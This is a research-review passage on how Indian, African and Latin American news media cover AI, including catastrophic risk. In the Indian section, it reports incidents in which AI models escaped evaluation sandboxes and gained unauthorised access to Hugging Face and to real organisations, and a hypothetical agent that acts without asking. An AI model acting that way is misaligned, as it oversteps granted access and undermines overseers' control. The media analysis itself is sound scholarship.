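A second gathering in New Delhi drew a more critical response. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India, China and Brazil, met there in September 2026 and issued a declaration that covered AI. In an opinion article in *The Pioneer*, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) complained that the declaration treated safety as just one desirable outcome alongside access, innovation and growth, and included no restraint on frontier AI development.

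### Extinction in editorials, columns and interviews

The September debate began in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that both companies were gambling with people's lives. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Reports of AI models escaping from test environments had already provided concrete examples of the risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

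Some of the articles Indian readers saw came from foreign outlets. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026), an explainer on the extinction debate, carried an illustration credited to *The Wall Street Journal*, which suggests the article came from there too. But within days, Indian writers were producing their own articles.

*Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial in the business daily Business Standard, welcomed public recognition of AI's "serious civilisational risks" but called the companies' talk of self-restraint little more than "performative virtue signalling". It doubted that they would slow down voluntarily, mainly because they had so much capital at stake. It cited an estimate that major AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds that year, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. It also saw the borrowing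 itself as a danger to the financial system. The editorial discussed Washington, Beijing and Silicon Valley but did not say what India should do.

People can distrust AI companies and still take the risk seriously. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published on the news site Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) described three camps: people who think AI may kill everyone, people who think AI executives are trying to fool everyone, and people who don't know. They proposed a fourth, for people who believe both that the executives may be deceiving the public and that AI may be deadly. The logic is sound, since a person's motive for giving a warning does not determine whether the warning is true. As support for the claim that AI may be deadly, they cited scientists with a smaller commercial stake in it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction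 seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to estimate it.

Mithun MK argued for a similar policy on different grounds. He accepted that there was room for doubt about extinction and wrote that no government should base policy on one researcher's worst-case forecast. He based his case on failures that had already happened. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he cited Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The proportion is tiny, but his argument depends on such breaches having occurred at all during tests designed to contain the models. He proposed that India open talks on a temporary pause, with outside inspectors inside the companies, agreed capability thresholds and a fixed review date.

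Kumar went furthest, in a column published on the eve of Gandhi's birthday. He built it around *ahimsa*, the principle of non-violence, arguing that few acts could be more violent than the extinction of humanity, and wrote that extinction could come within the decade. He noted that the European Union's AI law mainly regulates systems by their use, while a powerful model may acquire abilities that its original use gave no reason to expect. A customer-service system, for example, might learn to identify an organisation's mistakes and correct them without asking. Kumar therefore wanted India to set capability thresholds, so that testing and oversight become stricter as a system grows more capable, much as laboratories take greater precautions with more dangerous germs. He also wanted the IndiaAI Mission to pay for the testing.

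In both articles, the development frame and the fear of catastrophe support each other. Mithun MK wanted any pause to come with wider access to AI, public computing power and systems in local languages, because a pause without them would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". Kumar acknowledged that development and productivity are India's more immediate needs, but argued that the country should have a say over superintelligence because of its population and economic weight. A study that gave each article a single frame would miss part of its argument.

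Other outlets also carried calls for action. Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* (2026) started from AI's role in building the next generation of AI. *The AI Slowdown debate is back*, written by staff at the environmental magazine Down To Earth, explained why researchers want safety work to catch up before companies deploy frontier systems widely.

The Indian press also gave space to sceptics. In *Alarmist Intelligence*, S. Prasannarajan of *Open* magazine presented Amodei's warnings as part of a new wave of doomerism. The news site Rediff interviewed B. Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, one of India's leading engineering institutes. In the interview, *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026), he said that there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", because many decisions have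 to come between a system's output and any physical effect. This objection is serious where people still make those decisions, but weaker where AI agents can affect live computer systems directly, as in the incidents Mithun MK listed, in which models gained unauthorised access. Ravindran also said that governments can set legal limits and liability rules, but that AI companies must develop the technology to enforce them.

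Coverage continued after September. In late November Hindustan Times published *Aakash Singh Rathore* (2026), an interview with Rathore, who wrote a book called *Will AI Murder Us All*. The newspaper tagged the interview with specialist terms, including the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, however harmful to people. On December 5 *Tread Cautiously* (2026), an editorial in the regional daily The Hitavada, warned that rogue models could enter a country's defence or economic systems and set off a disaster. It argued that digital sovereignty requires regulated access to AI as well as free access. As with earlier coverage, the editorial responded to news from the United States, in this case a warning from an Anthropic executive.

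The Indian press had at least one domestic event to report before the September debate. ThePrint covered Samuel Shadrach, a graduate of an IIT and of Berkeley, on the thirteenth day of his hunger strike in Bengaluru against an AI takeover. It mentioned the protest's links to the United States and Britain in the headline.

These articles disprove the claim that Indian media have no home-grown coverage of catastrophic risk, but they don't show that such coverage is common. There are about a dozen of them from a few months, a tiny share of what these outlets publish. Most are opinion pieces, explainers or interviews, and few contain original reporting on the danger. *Business Standard* marked both of its articles as premium, so many Indian readers would not have seen them in full. Most of the writers were responding to Americans, so Indian interest could fade when the American news does.

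The older priorities also remained. *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported analysts' view that India is not yet pushing the AI frontier and that its more immediate concern is spreading the technology and managing the consequences.

### Hindi and other Indian languages

All of these articles are in English. No content analysis of AI coverage in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Telugu or Malayalam newspapers appears to have been published, and the large international comparisons that include India used English-language articles. It is therefore unclear whether the development frame is stronger in Hindi, or whether the September debate reached people who read only Hindi. The PIB explainer shows that Hindi newsrooms have access to a ready-to-print version of the government's account, but not how many editors used it.

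Several publishers could easily have covered the extinction debate in other Indian languages as well as English. *Business Standard* and Newslaundry run Hindi sites, *Down To Earth* has editions in Hindi and Malayalam, and *Hindustan Times* publishes in Bengali and Telugu. A researcher could start by checking which of the September articles these publishers translated, and what they ran in those languages instead.

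A full count of Hindi coverage would take more care than an English one because AI goes by several names. The PIB explainer's title uses both the English words, spelled in Hindi script, and the Hindi term *kritrim buddhimatta*, while a headline writer might use only the initials. A search for only the formal Hindi term would probably find many official and educational texts but miss news stories written more casually, making Hindi coverage look closer to the government's version than it is.

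## AI in African news media

In 2022 and 2023, African news sites filed their AI stories mainly under technology, general news and business. The coverage included promises of better farming and health care and warnings about job losses, deepfakes and fraud. Researchers have described this mix of hope and fear but have not measured the balance. There is even less evidence on how African journalists cover catastrophic risk.

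### A sample from 26 countries

The broadest study is *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025), by four media researchers at universities in South Africa and Britain. It analysed 724 online articles published between June 2022 and December 2023. That period includes the release of ChatGPT and, in 2023, the first widely publicised warnings about extinction, but it predates the events of 2025 and 2026.

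The researchers started with 44,572 links from CivicSignal, a news archive that belongs to Code for Africa, a network of data journalism and civic technology groups. They kept only articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline, which left 7,699 from 26 countries. South Africa and Nigeria supplied 73% of these. To keep these two countries from dominating the sample, the researchers planned to draw 100 articles at random from each of the six countries with the most articles and to take every article from the other 20.

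| Country | Articles found | Share of all found | Articles selected | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2,849 | 37% | 100 | 11% |
| Nigeria | 2,749 | 36% | 100 | 11% |
| Ghana | 893 | 12% | 89 | 9% |
| Kenya | 598 | 8% | 80 | 8% |
| Uganda | 146 | 2% | 146 | 15% |
| Libya | 116 | 2% | 85 | 9% |
| 20 other countries | 348 | 5% | 348 | 37% |

The sample included all 146 Ugandan articles despite the limit, making Uganda the largest contributor. Of the 948 articles selected, 224 had dead links or unreadable text, leaving 724. The researchers call the 26 countries Anglophone, but the list includes Mali, Chad, Libya and Morocco, where most news is in French or Arabic. Mali and Libya together supplied nearly twice as many of the selected articles as Kenya.

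The limit gives smaller countries more weight in the sample, so the published percentages could be some way off for African online news as a whole. For example, if 20% of South African and Nigerian AI articles ran in technology sections, against 40% in other countries, the selected articles would give a figure of about 36%, while the true share among all 7,699 would be about 25%.

### Where the articles ran and what they said

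Technology sections carried 36% of the articles, general news 24% and business 19%. Opinion pages carried 6%, science and internet news 5% each, entertainment 2% and education 1%. Sections such as lifestyle, government and sport carried another 21%. These figures add up to 119%, and Nkoala and colleagues do not explain why. Some sites may have filed one article under two headings. If instead every percentage is too high by the same proportion, technology would still have the largest share, at about 30%, and business would have about 16%.

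The researchers read the articles closely and found three strands, which they call optimistic, pessimistic and pragmatic. The optimistic strand presents AI as solving problems that readers already know. *The Midweek Sun* in Botswana wrote of its potential to "revolutionise systems", *The Guardian* in Nigeria described how it could transform small businesses, and IT News Africa covered its uses in medicine.

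The pessimistic articles were about harm to workers, artists and victims of crime. A South African site used the word "bloodbath" about jobs. Ethiopia's Addis Insight covered deepfakes as a threat to creative work, and Ghana's Yen reported on sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. The pragmatic articles were explainers and neutral updates, such as those on Alwihda Info in Chad and KahawaTungu in Kenya.

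These examples do not establish national attitudes, because the same outlet can appear in both the optimistic and pessimistic strands. *Egypt Independent* published an optimistic article on faster administration and, five weeks later, a pessimistic one on imitations of musicians. *The East African*, a regional weekly, also appears in both strands. Journalists seem to be similarly divided. Umejei, Ayisi and colleagues interviewed reporters in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa about using AI at work for *Artificial Intelligence and Journalism in Four African Countries*, and they also described optimists, pessimists and pragmatists.

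### Whether the coverage feeds hype

Nkoala and colleagues argue that this coverage feeds hype, by which they mean inflated claims about AI and a fixation on adopting and funding it. They draw on the American critic Kenneth Burke, who held that people are persuaded when they feel they have something in common with the speaker. A writer who says AI will revolutionise farming, for instance, assumes that readers are also frustrated with outdated farming, and offers AI as a shared solution.

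On this view, placing a story in the technology section presents AI as a new and impressive tool, and placing it in the business section presents it as a source of income. The vocabulary has the same effect. The 60 most frequent words included "technology", "data", "new", "development", "company" and "business", along with Google, Microsoft and ChatGPT. Words such as "ethics" and "bias" were relatively rare. The researchers fear that governments and investors who read such coverage will rush to adopt AI without consulting the people it affects.

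The placement figures are weak evidence for this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, also says that the section in which an article appears influences how people see AI. But a technology page can carry investigations of police cameras as well as news of phone launches, and in a small newsroom the technology reporter may be the only person who writes about AI.

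Word counts, like topic models, do not show a writer's stance. Nkoala and colleagues acknowledge that a word such as "innovation" can be used critically or approvingly, and say that their close reading compensated for this. They also take the rarity of the words "Africa" and "African" as a sign that the articles neglected local needs. This inference is doubtful, because a Kenyan reporter writing for Kenyans would normally say "Kenya" or "Nairobi".

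Nkoala and colleagues' most important claim is that optimism often "dwarfed" the negative articles, but they do not say how many articles were optimistic and how many were negative. Three of them coded a subset separately and settled their differences by discussion, without publishing a measure of agreement. Their summary for general readers, *Hype and Western values are shaping AI reporting in Africa*, published in Daily Maverick, says that discussion of employment, inequality and cultural values was "largely missing". Yet the journal article describes "numerous" pieces that express deep concern about AI, including prominent concerns about job losses.

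The researchers' definition of hype is also too broad. They say pessimistic articles add to hype by making AI seem powerful, and neutral explainers add to it by raising interest. If hopeful, fearful and neutral articles all count as hype, almost no article about AI could be evidence against their argument.

The study also has no comparison group, so African newspapers' optimism about AI could be their usual tone. Piper and Pearman compared AI articles with articles on other subjects from the same newspapers and found that Indian papers were positive about most things. The focus on business extends beyond Africa. CARMA's analysis of worldwide coverage in 2025 found that business adoption of AI received nearly ten times as much attention as the disruption of jobs and skills, Middle East AI News reported.

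One better test would be to code the tone of African articles and check whether they become more enthusiastic when they rely on company sources. *Disappointment or hype* coded AI articles in three leading American dailies and found their tone generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own products. Company sources are likely to matter in the African coverage too, because the 724 articles include many press releases. Another test would be to look for official language in the news by comparing official statements with the articles that followed. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) draws on 35 such statements, made by ten African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026.

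### Earlier and narrower studies

The emphasis on business is older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Susan Brokensha published a study of whether journalists in South African online news presented AI as a friend or a foe. Nkoala and colleagues report that the most common topic in the study was "Business, finance, and the economy".

Nigerian newspapers gave AI little space in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Reportage in Select Nigerian Newspapers* (Guanah, Obi and Ginikachukwu, 2020) found 64 AI stories in *The Punch*, *The Guardian* and *Vanguard* that year. Most were photographs, and few appeared prominently. The researchers present 64 as the total for the year, but they sampled 285 of the 1,095 editions. If all 64 came from the sample, the year's total would be about 246, or one story in every four or five editions.

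*Friends or Foes* (Mohammed, Elega and colleagues, 2024) measured the tone of news coverage, but only of AI in African journalism. The researchers used Google News to collect 73 articles published by 52 outlets between 2021 and 2024. Software scored the sentiment of each passage, and the researchers reread some of the text to check the scores. They judged 55% of the articles moderately positive, 36% moderately negative and 4% very negative.

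Ethical problems such as misinformation and bias came up in 48% of the articles, and the power of large technology companies in 26%. Only three articles (4%) raised the loss of journalists' jobs. Other articles played down this risk, including one that quoted Kadaria Ahmed, founder of the Nigerian station RadioNow, as saying that AI would not take anyone's job "unless you are a lazy journalist". AI's effect on media finances was presented as small so far in 30% of the articles, while 19% predicted that it would help.

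These results do not apply to AI news in general, because journalists writing about their own trade have a personal stake in it. The subject may also make the coverage more negative than usual. Piper and Pearman found that AI stories about media and entertainment were among the most negative in North American newspapers, while those about health care and finance were more favourable. But Mohammed and colleagues included "innovation" among their search terms, which probably brought in more hopeful articles. It is not known which of these opposing biases is stronger.

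The list of 73 articles gives a glimpse of differences within the continent, with 24 under Nigeria, 11 under South Africa, 10 under Kenya and one under Egypt. Three Kenyan headlines are about rules for using AI in newsrooms, after the Media Council of Kenya appointed a 29-member team to write guidelines. Several Nigerian headlines announce grants, workshops and fact-checking tools from a media development centre in Abuja. In Zimbabwe, where newspapers were losing readers and advertisers, the *Zimbabwe Independent* argued that AI could make newsrooms cheaper to run. Local events and financial troubles seem to explain these differences at least as well as national attitudes to technology do.

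There appears to be no content analysis of AI coverage in Nigerian or Kenyan newspapers from 2025 or 2026, and CARMA's newer figures do not separate Africa from the Middle East.

### Catastrophic risk and African critics of AI

None of these African studies counted warnings about extinction or loss of control. Allaham and colleagues did count them across 27 countries, and Africa ranked last of six regions, though the evidence for that ranking is uncertain.

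Such warnings did reach African readers. The pessimistic examples quoted by Nkoala and colleagues include a Zambian article on AI's "growing dangers" and a Ugandan one that called it potentially "quite scary". Both appeared on 2 May 2023, the day after news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. The BBC used both phrases in its report on Hinton's departure, so the two articles were probably versions of that report. Nkoala and colleagues grouped them with coverage of fake songs and lost jobs, so their results cannot show how much of the pessimism concerned catastrophe.

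African writers have also produced their own criticism of AI. In 2025 the South African weekly Mail & Guardian published a column called "The mirage of AI", which offered a "reality check" on promises of a technological utopia. Ten days later it ran a piece on labour disputes by the academics Letlhokwa George Mpedi and Tshilidzi Marwala. They argued that AI could make disputes cheaper to resolve and spare people long journeys, but warned of bias. Bias is a safety concern in the everyday sense, since it could deny a worker a fair hearing.

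Other writers have focused on who controls the technology. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2025) urged African journalists to treat AI as "a fundamental question of power, democracy and self-determination" instead of a story of progress. Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) contrasted two stories about the continent. In one, AI lets African countries "leapfrog", or skip a stage of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. In the other, AI creates a new extraction economy, in which the value flows abroad.

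These articles are evidence of independent African criticism, but not of home-grown coverage of catastrophic risk. A writer can want more African control over AI without having a view on whether frontier models might escape human control. Indian newspapers responded to the American warnings of September 2026 with their own editorials and columns. It is unclear whether newspapers in Lagos, Nairobi or Johannesburg did the same, but a search of their archives could settle the question.

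### Other languages and radio

Searching headlines for the English words "AI" and "artificial intelligence" excludes most of the press in French, where the usual terms are *IA* and *intelligence artificielle*, and in Portuguese and Arabic. CivicSignal returned one link from Angola and none from Mozambique even before Nkoala and colleagues filtered the headlines. They suggest future research on French, Portuguese, Arabic and indigenous African languages. Mohammed and colleagues accepted articles in any language, but they used English keywords and found only English articles.

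*News, Society, and Democracy* (2025) provides some indirect evidence about Arabic-language media. It examined AI coverage by BBC Arabic, Al Jazeera, CNBC Arabic and DW Arabic from April to October 2023. Al Jazeera made the most use of positive frames, such as economic and social progress, while most of the negative frames, including the fear that AI will replace people, came from the BBC. Both have audiences in North Africa, but none of the four is an African outlet, and an Egyptian state newspaper might cover AI quite differently.

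No one seems to have measured AI coverage in Swahili or Hausa. A Swahili search would need to include both *akili bandia* and *akili mnemba*, since writers use both for AI. In *Framing AI discourse*, Wairegi, Ondili and colleagues (2022) looked beyond newspapers in Kenya and South Africa, but they studied Twitter, which only a small part of either population uses.

Radio may be the largest gap in this evidence. Only 39% of Nigerians use the internet, and national broadcasters remain key sources of information for most people there, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nigeria* (2025) page. The 724 articles include at least one from a radio station, Eye Radio in South Sudan, but it is text from the station's website. To study what listeners hear, researchers would have to record and transcribe broadcasts, including phone-in programmes, where callers may raise fears about AI that newspapers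 have not printed.

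## AI in the press of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Chile

Researchers who have studied the Brazilian, Argentine and Chilean press describe most AI coverage as hopeful or uncritical, and focused on companies and their products. None of them counted how many articles mention catastrophic risk, but those who read articles closely did find such fears. *Folha de S. Paulo* in Brazil compared AI with nuclear weapons, and Argentina's most popular news sites ran bleak articles about the future of humanity. There is much less evidence on the Mexican press.

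### Tone across the region

ILIA's *Percepción*, the media chapter of the 2023 Latin American AI Index, is the only one of these studies to apply a single method to all four countries. It covers 17,384 online news articles from 12 countries, published between late 2022 and May 2023, that mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning. Software classified 42% of the articles as positive, 13% as negative and the rest as neutral.

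Brazil's share of negative articles was nearly double the regional average, which puts it a little under 25%. The share was only 9% in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which the researchers treated as one group. In the group of Mexico, Costa Rica and Panama, positive articles outnumbered neutral ones.

Language may explain part of Brazil's figure. Brazil is the only mainly Portuguese-speaking country of the 12, and sentiment software can give different results in different languages. In the researchers' Twitter results, the software labelled 63% of Brazilian messages neutral but only 16% of those from the Mexican group, which may also reflect a language effect.

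Sentiment is also a poor guide to an article's subject. A warning about extinction and a complaint about a faulty chatbot would both score as negative, while a report on Nvidia's rising share price would probably score as positive.

### Sorting Brazilian news by topic

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, looked more closely at what the articles were about. They started with 7,514 texts that mentioned "artificial intelligence" and appeared in 13 popular Brazilian outlets between July 2023 and February 2024. To remove passing mentions, they scored how prominent the phrase was in each text and dropped texts that scored below the median, unless the headline mentioned AI. This left 3,560 articles.

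They then ran a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It ignores word order and treats each article as a mixture of topics, each with its own typical vocabulary:

P(word in article) = Σ P(topic in article) × P(word in topic)

Suppose an article is 70% about elections and 30% about new products. If "risk" makes up 1% of the words in the elections topic and 0.2% in the products topic, its predicted share of the article's words is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.2% = 0.76%. The software adjusts the mixtures and vocabularies until the predicted word counts fit the real ones as closely as possible.

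Hernandes and Corsi compared versions with 8 to 20 topics and chose the one with 19, because the main words of each topic occurred together most consistently in that version. They read the ten most typical articles in each topic to work out what it was about, and grouped the topics into four categories. They discarded four topics that had only 18 articles in total.

Hernandes and Corsi checked the result with a second program, BERTopic. It uses a language model trained on Portuguese to turn each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then groups articles with similar numbers. They required at least 40 articles per topic. BERTopic leaves out articles that fit no group well, and judging by the published totals, it left out 1,011.

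| Category | LDA | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1,574 (44%) | 556 (16%) |
| Society | 927 (26%) | 944 (27%) |
| Products | 818 (23%) | 647 (18%) |
| Culture | 223 (6%) | 402 (11%) |
| Discarded or unassigned | 18 (1%) | 1,011 (28%) |

Hernandes and Corsi conclude that workplace uses and product launches dominate Brazilian coverage and that society's concerns get limited space. The LDA column supports this, but Society is the largest category in the BERTopic column. Most of the difference comes from one LDA topic, "uses in work", which has 1,089 articles, compared with 266 in BERTopic's work topic.

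The main words of the LDA topic were forms of "technology", "company", "data", "develop" and "human". These words are so broad that the topic may have collected many articles about AI in general, including some that had little to do with work. Hernandes and Corsi read the ten most typical of the 1,089 articles, so they were unlikely to see the exceptions.

The two models' groupings are only moderately similar, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.45. This index measures how often both models put a pair of articles in the same group or both put them in different groups, corrected for chance. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means identical groupings.

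Some of the disagreement is harmless. For example, LDA puts elections and regulation in one topic, while BERTopic gives international regulation its own, and each such split makes the two models disagree on many pairs of articles. The large topic on work has a bigger effect because it supplies more than half of the pairs that LDA grouped together. Hernandes and Corsi also excluded the articles that BERTopic left unassigned, so 0.45 describes only the articles that were easier to classify.

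Other results support their view that technology companies set much of the agenda. Fifteen of the 20 most-mentioned names were connected to such companies, led by ChatGPT with 2,922 mentions. The only Brazilian institution among the 20 was the Superior Electoral Court, which issued rules on AI in campaigns during the period.

Coverage also followed events. The outlets published about 15 AI articles on an average day, but 53 on July 13, 2023, when Google launched its Bard chatbot in Brazil. Fake images were the only social issue that received fairly steady attention. Newsrooms that follow events have little to report about a danger that has not yet caused a dramatic one, unless somebody prominent issues a warning.

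### Nuclear comparisons in *Folha de S. Paulo*

Neither model produced a topic on human extinction. "Frankenstein" is among the main words of one LDA topic, but only because a Brazilian book prize disqualified AI-assisted illustrations for an edition of the novel.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined how *Folha*, *The New York Times* and the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* wrote about AI between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a summary of their 2025 journal article, comparisons with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change were common in all three. The summary presents these comparisons as examples of how newspapers portray existential fears.

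This is compatible with the topic counts, because each method would miss what the other finds. LDA models each article as a mixture of topics, but the published table counts each article only once, under one topic. A report on Sam Altman's dismissal as head of OpenAI that mentions, near the end, that some researchers fear losing control of AI would count as a story about Altman. If 100 of the 3,560 articles had such a passage, spread across stories about Altman, regulation and new chatbots, *Folha*'s readers could come across the idea every week without it forming a topic.

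One BERTopic topic, which Hernandes and Corsi labelled international news and regulation, contains 188 articles, or about 5% of the total. Its main words are "risks", "technology", "security", "countries" and "said". The topic could well include articles about catastrophic risk, but it could also include articles about data protection or trade.

Discourse analysis can show that a writer compares AI to nuclear weapons and how the writer uses the comparison, but not how often readers see it. Writers also mean different things by it. One columnist may mention nuclear weapons out of fear of extinction, and another to argue for an international inspection agency.

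The studies also cover different periods. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Magalhães and Smit's study covers the month of that statement, while Hernandes and Corsi's starts a month later. The statement may help explain why newspapers in three countries made the same comparison. *Folha*'s use of the comparison is therefore weak evidence of home-grown concern, particularly since Brazilian outlets reprint articles from *The New York Times* and the BBC.

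Magalhães and Smit dispute the idea that journalists simply hype AI. They found that all three newspapers covered struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and treated the future course of AI as uncertain. But the newspapers also presented AI's arrival as unavoidable. Magalhães argues that this serves large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. This criticism matters for catastrophic risk because readers who believe nobody can stop or slow AI may see little point in regulating it, even if they fear it.

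### Argentine news before and after the warnings of 2023

Two studies of Argentine news sites cover periods that overlap by only about a week, in early 2023, just before the best-known warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Sandoval (2024), published in the Uruguayan journal *Dixit*, covers the earlier period. Sandoval used Google to search five outlets (*La Nación*, *Clarín*, *Página/12*, Infobae and MDZ Online) for articles on AI, robots and automation. Sandoval found 1,263 relevant articles, dated from 2001 to March 1, 2023, and coded a representative sample of 295.

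The coding used Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears, which researchers also applied to Indian and Chinese newspapers. Sandoval added one hope, that machines can do things people cannot do safely, and two fears, deception and surveillance. About three-quarters of the articles mentioned a hope or fear. Of those, just over half mentioned only hopes, a third mentioned both, and 15% only fears.

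The most common hope was that machines would make work easier (94 mentions), and the most common fear was that they would replace workers (48), followed by deception. The published percentages imply that a machine uprising, the fear closest to catastrophic risk, appeared in at most about 37 of the 295 articles, or one in eight, and possibly in far fewer.

The most common fear at Infobae, however, was an uprising, in which machines turn on people. Yet its coverage was also the most optimistic of the five outlets, with a ratio of hopes to fears of 2.3 to 1.

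Nearly a quarter of the articles expressed neither hope nor fear. Many of them showed what AI could produce, such as pictures of Lionel Messi as an old man. Sandoval suggests that such articles may make AI seem ordinary and reduce anxiety about it. Business people made up 42% of the sources, while officials, who have the power to make rules, made up only 5%.

Azzara (2023), in *Encuadres en la cobertura sobre IA en Argentina*, studied 20 articles from each of five popular news sites (Infobae, TN, *Clarín*, *La Nación* and A24), choosing those that the site listed as "most relevant" on AI in the second week of June 2023. The 100 articles had appeared between February 22 and June 17.

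Twenty-three of the articles were entirely about how AI would affect the future of humanity, and 16 of those warned of risks and described a bleak future. This seems high compared with the 27-country count, in which fewer than 3% of AI articles mentioned existential risk at all, but "the future of humanity" is a broader category. Some of the 16 may have warned about unemployment or false information. If only four were about extinction or loss of control, they would make up 4% of the articles.

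Azzara's figure is probably too high for the whole year, because the sample covers the months when the warnings received the most attention and a site's ranking may favour dramatic articles. The study also reports no check by a second coder. But it does show that several mainstream Argentine sites published whole articles about dark predictions for AI, and listed them where people looking for AI news could easily find them.

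Overall, the 100 articles still presented the future as promising. Many explained how to use new tools or make images for social media, and A24 often wrote about improvements in local industry. Coverage of AI regulation was mostly unfavourable, with some articles treating it as a loss of freedom and others criticising how governments were pursuing it. Argentine readers could therefore find alarming predictions and arguments against rules on the same sites. Persuading them that AI is dangerous might not be enough to make them support international controls.

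### Chilean newspapers and the limits of a word list

The Chilean research draws on far more articles than the Argentine studies. *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,784 articles published between 2008 and 2023 in four dailies. The conservative *El Mercurio* supplied 53% of them, including all those from before 2020. The rest came from *La Tercera*, the business daily *Diario Financiero* and the popular newspaper *La Cuarta*.

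An LDA model with 30 topics showed that the coverage strongly emphasized technology and industry. The national applications included systems that save water and energy in vineyards, dairy farms and mines. This is a development frame, but a more practical one than the Indian stories about becoming a technology power. The mix of topics had hardly changed since 2015, apart from a rise in stories about generative AI in 2023.

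Valderrama Barragán and colleagues say the model was not very good at detecting criticism, so they built a list of words for eight critical issues, including privacy, discrimination, insecure work, disinformation and damage to the environment. They found few mentions of most of these issues, although some became more common in 2023.

The list had no category for extinction or loss of control, so a low count of criticism doesn't mean that the newspapers ignored these risks. Word lists can also count praise as criticism. Most matches for environmental problems were mentions of climate change, and many came from articles that presented AI as a solution, such as one about Google's plans to help the world adapt.

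In their close reading, the researchers found that articles on robotics often discussed whether machines would surpass people. Some headlines were firm denials, such as "Robots will never surpass humans". Some journalists or their sources evidently thought the fear was common enough to need rebutting, and Chilean readers encountered it partly through these rebuttals.

Large questions also came up in the culture pages. Topics on art, books and philosophy made up 726 articles, or about 11%. These included reviews of science fiction and of *Maniac*, Benjamín Labatut's novel about the mathematician John von Neumann and the origins of AI. An earlier version of the research, published in ILIA, lists interviews and articles featuring intellectuals such as Yuval Noah Harari, who has often warned about AI. Studies that look only at technology and business sections would miss this material.

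### Mexico

None of these studies reports results for Mexico alone. ILIA measured a positive tone in news articles from a group of three countries that includes Mexico, but it doesn't give a separate figure for Mexico. Articles about an "AI revolution" were 5 percentage points more common in this group than in the region as a whole, and articles about AI and blockchain were 5 points less common.

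Research on neighbouring countries is a poor substitute for studies of these four. *La IA como noticia* (2026) examined 348 articles from nine Costa Rican sites in 2022 and 2024, and found that coverage had broadened from technology and jobs to society and education. But Mexico's media market is much larger than Costa Rica's.

The Argentine findings may be relevant to Mexico because Infobae also publishes for Mexican audiences. If its Mexican coverage resembles its Argentine coverage, some Mexicans have read about machine uprisings alongside many positive stories about AI. A useful first study would code articles from *El Universal*, *Reforma*, *La Jornada* and Infobae's Mexican edition, to distinguish what Mexican newsrooms write from coverage produced elsewhere.

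### How the four countries compare

The table below sets out the main evidence. The figures in different columns come from different methods, so they don't provide a ranking.

| | Brazil | Argentina | Chile | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data | February 2024 | June 2023 | 2023 for topics, 2025 for people mentioned | May 2023 |
| Tone | Negative share nearly twice the regional average | Hopes about 1.7 times as common as fears | Enthusiastic, with little criticism | Mostly positive or neutral, in a group with two other countries |
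| Prominent topics | AI at work, new products, fake images | Business, entertainment, how to use new tools | Technology, business, the arts | No separate figures |
| Signs of catastrophic risk | Nuclear comparisons in *Folha* | 16 of 100 articles bleak about humanity's future | Articles on whether robots will surpass people | No separate figures |

The emphasis on companies is the most consistent finding, whether articles were coded by hand or with software. Local stories differ more. Brazilian outlets wrote about elections and deepfakes, after a decade of online disinformation had damaged trust in the country's institutions. *La Nación* in Argentina covered AI for crop spraying and cereals, and *El Mercurio* gave more attention to farming than the other Chilean dailies.

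The hopeful tone is harder to interpret because none of these researchers compared AI articles with articles on other subjects from the same outlets, a comparison that Piper and Pearman did make for India. Coverage of lithium or electric cars in Chilean business pages, for instance, might be just as hopeful.

The Argentine evidence on catastrophic risk is the strongest, because Azzara counted whole articles and found them on several sites. The Brazilian evidence comes from one elite newspaper. The Chilean evidence suggests that the subject was familiar, but is less informative about how seriously journalists took it. All three cases are evidence that Latin American media did not ignore the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. They don't show who first wrote the warnings, and Sandoval found that only 44% of the AI articles in the five Argentine outlets were clearly the outlets' own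 work.

### Coverage in 2024 and 2025

Most of these findings date from a time when AI systems were far weaker. *Inteligencia artificial y género en la prensa chilena* (Humeres, Vega-Poblete and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest large collection, 12,531 articles from the same four Chilean dailies for 2020 to 2025.

Comparing the two Chilean collections suggests that *La Tercera*, *La Cuarta* and *Diario Financiero* published 3,200 AI articles from 2020 to 2023 and roughly 4,400 in 2024 and 2025. Their average output rose from about 800 articles a year to about 2,200.

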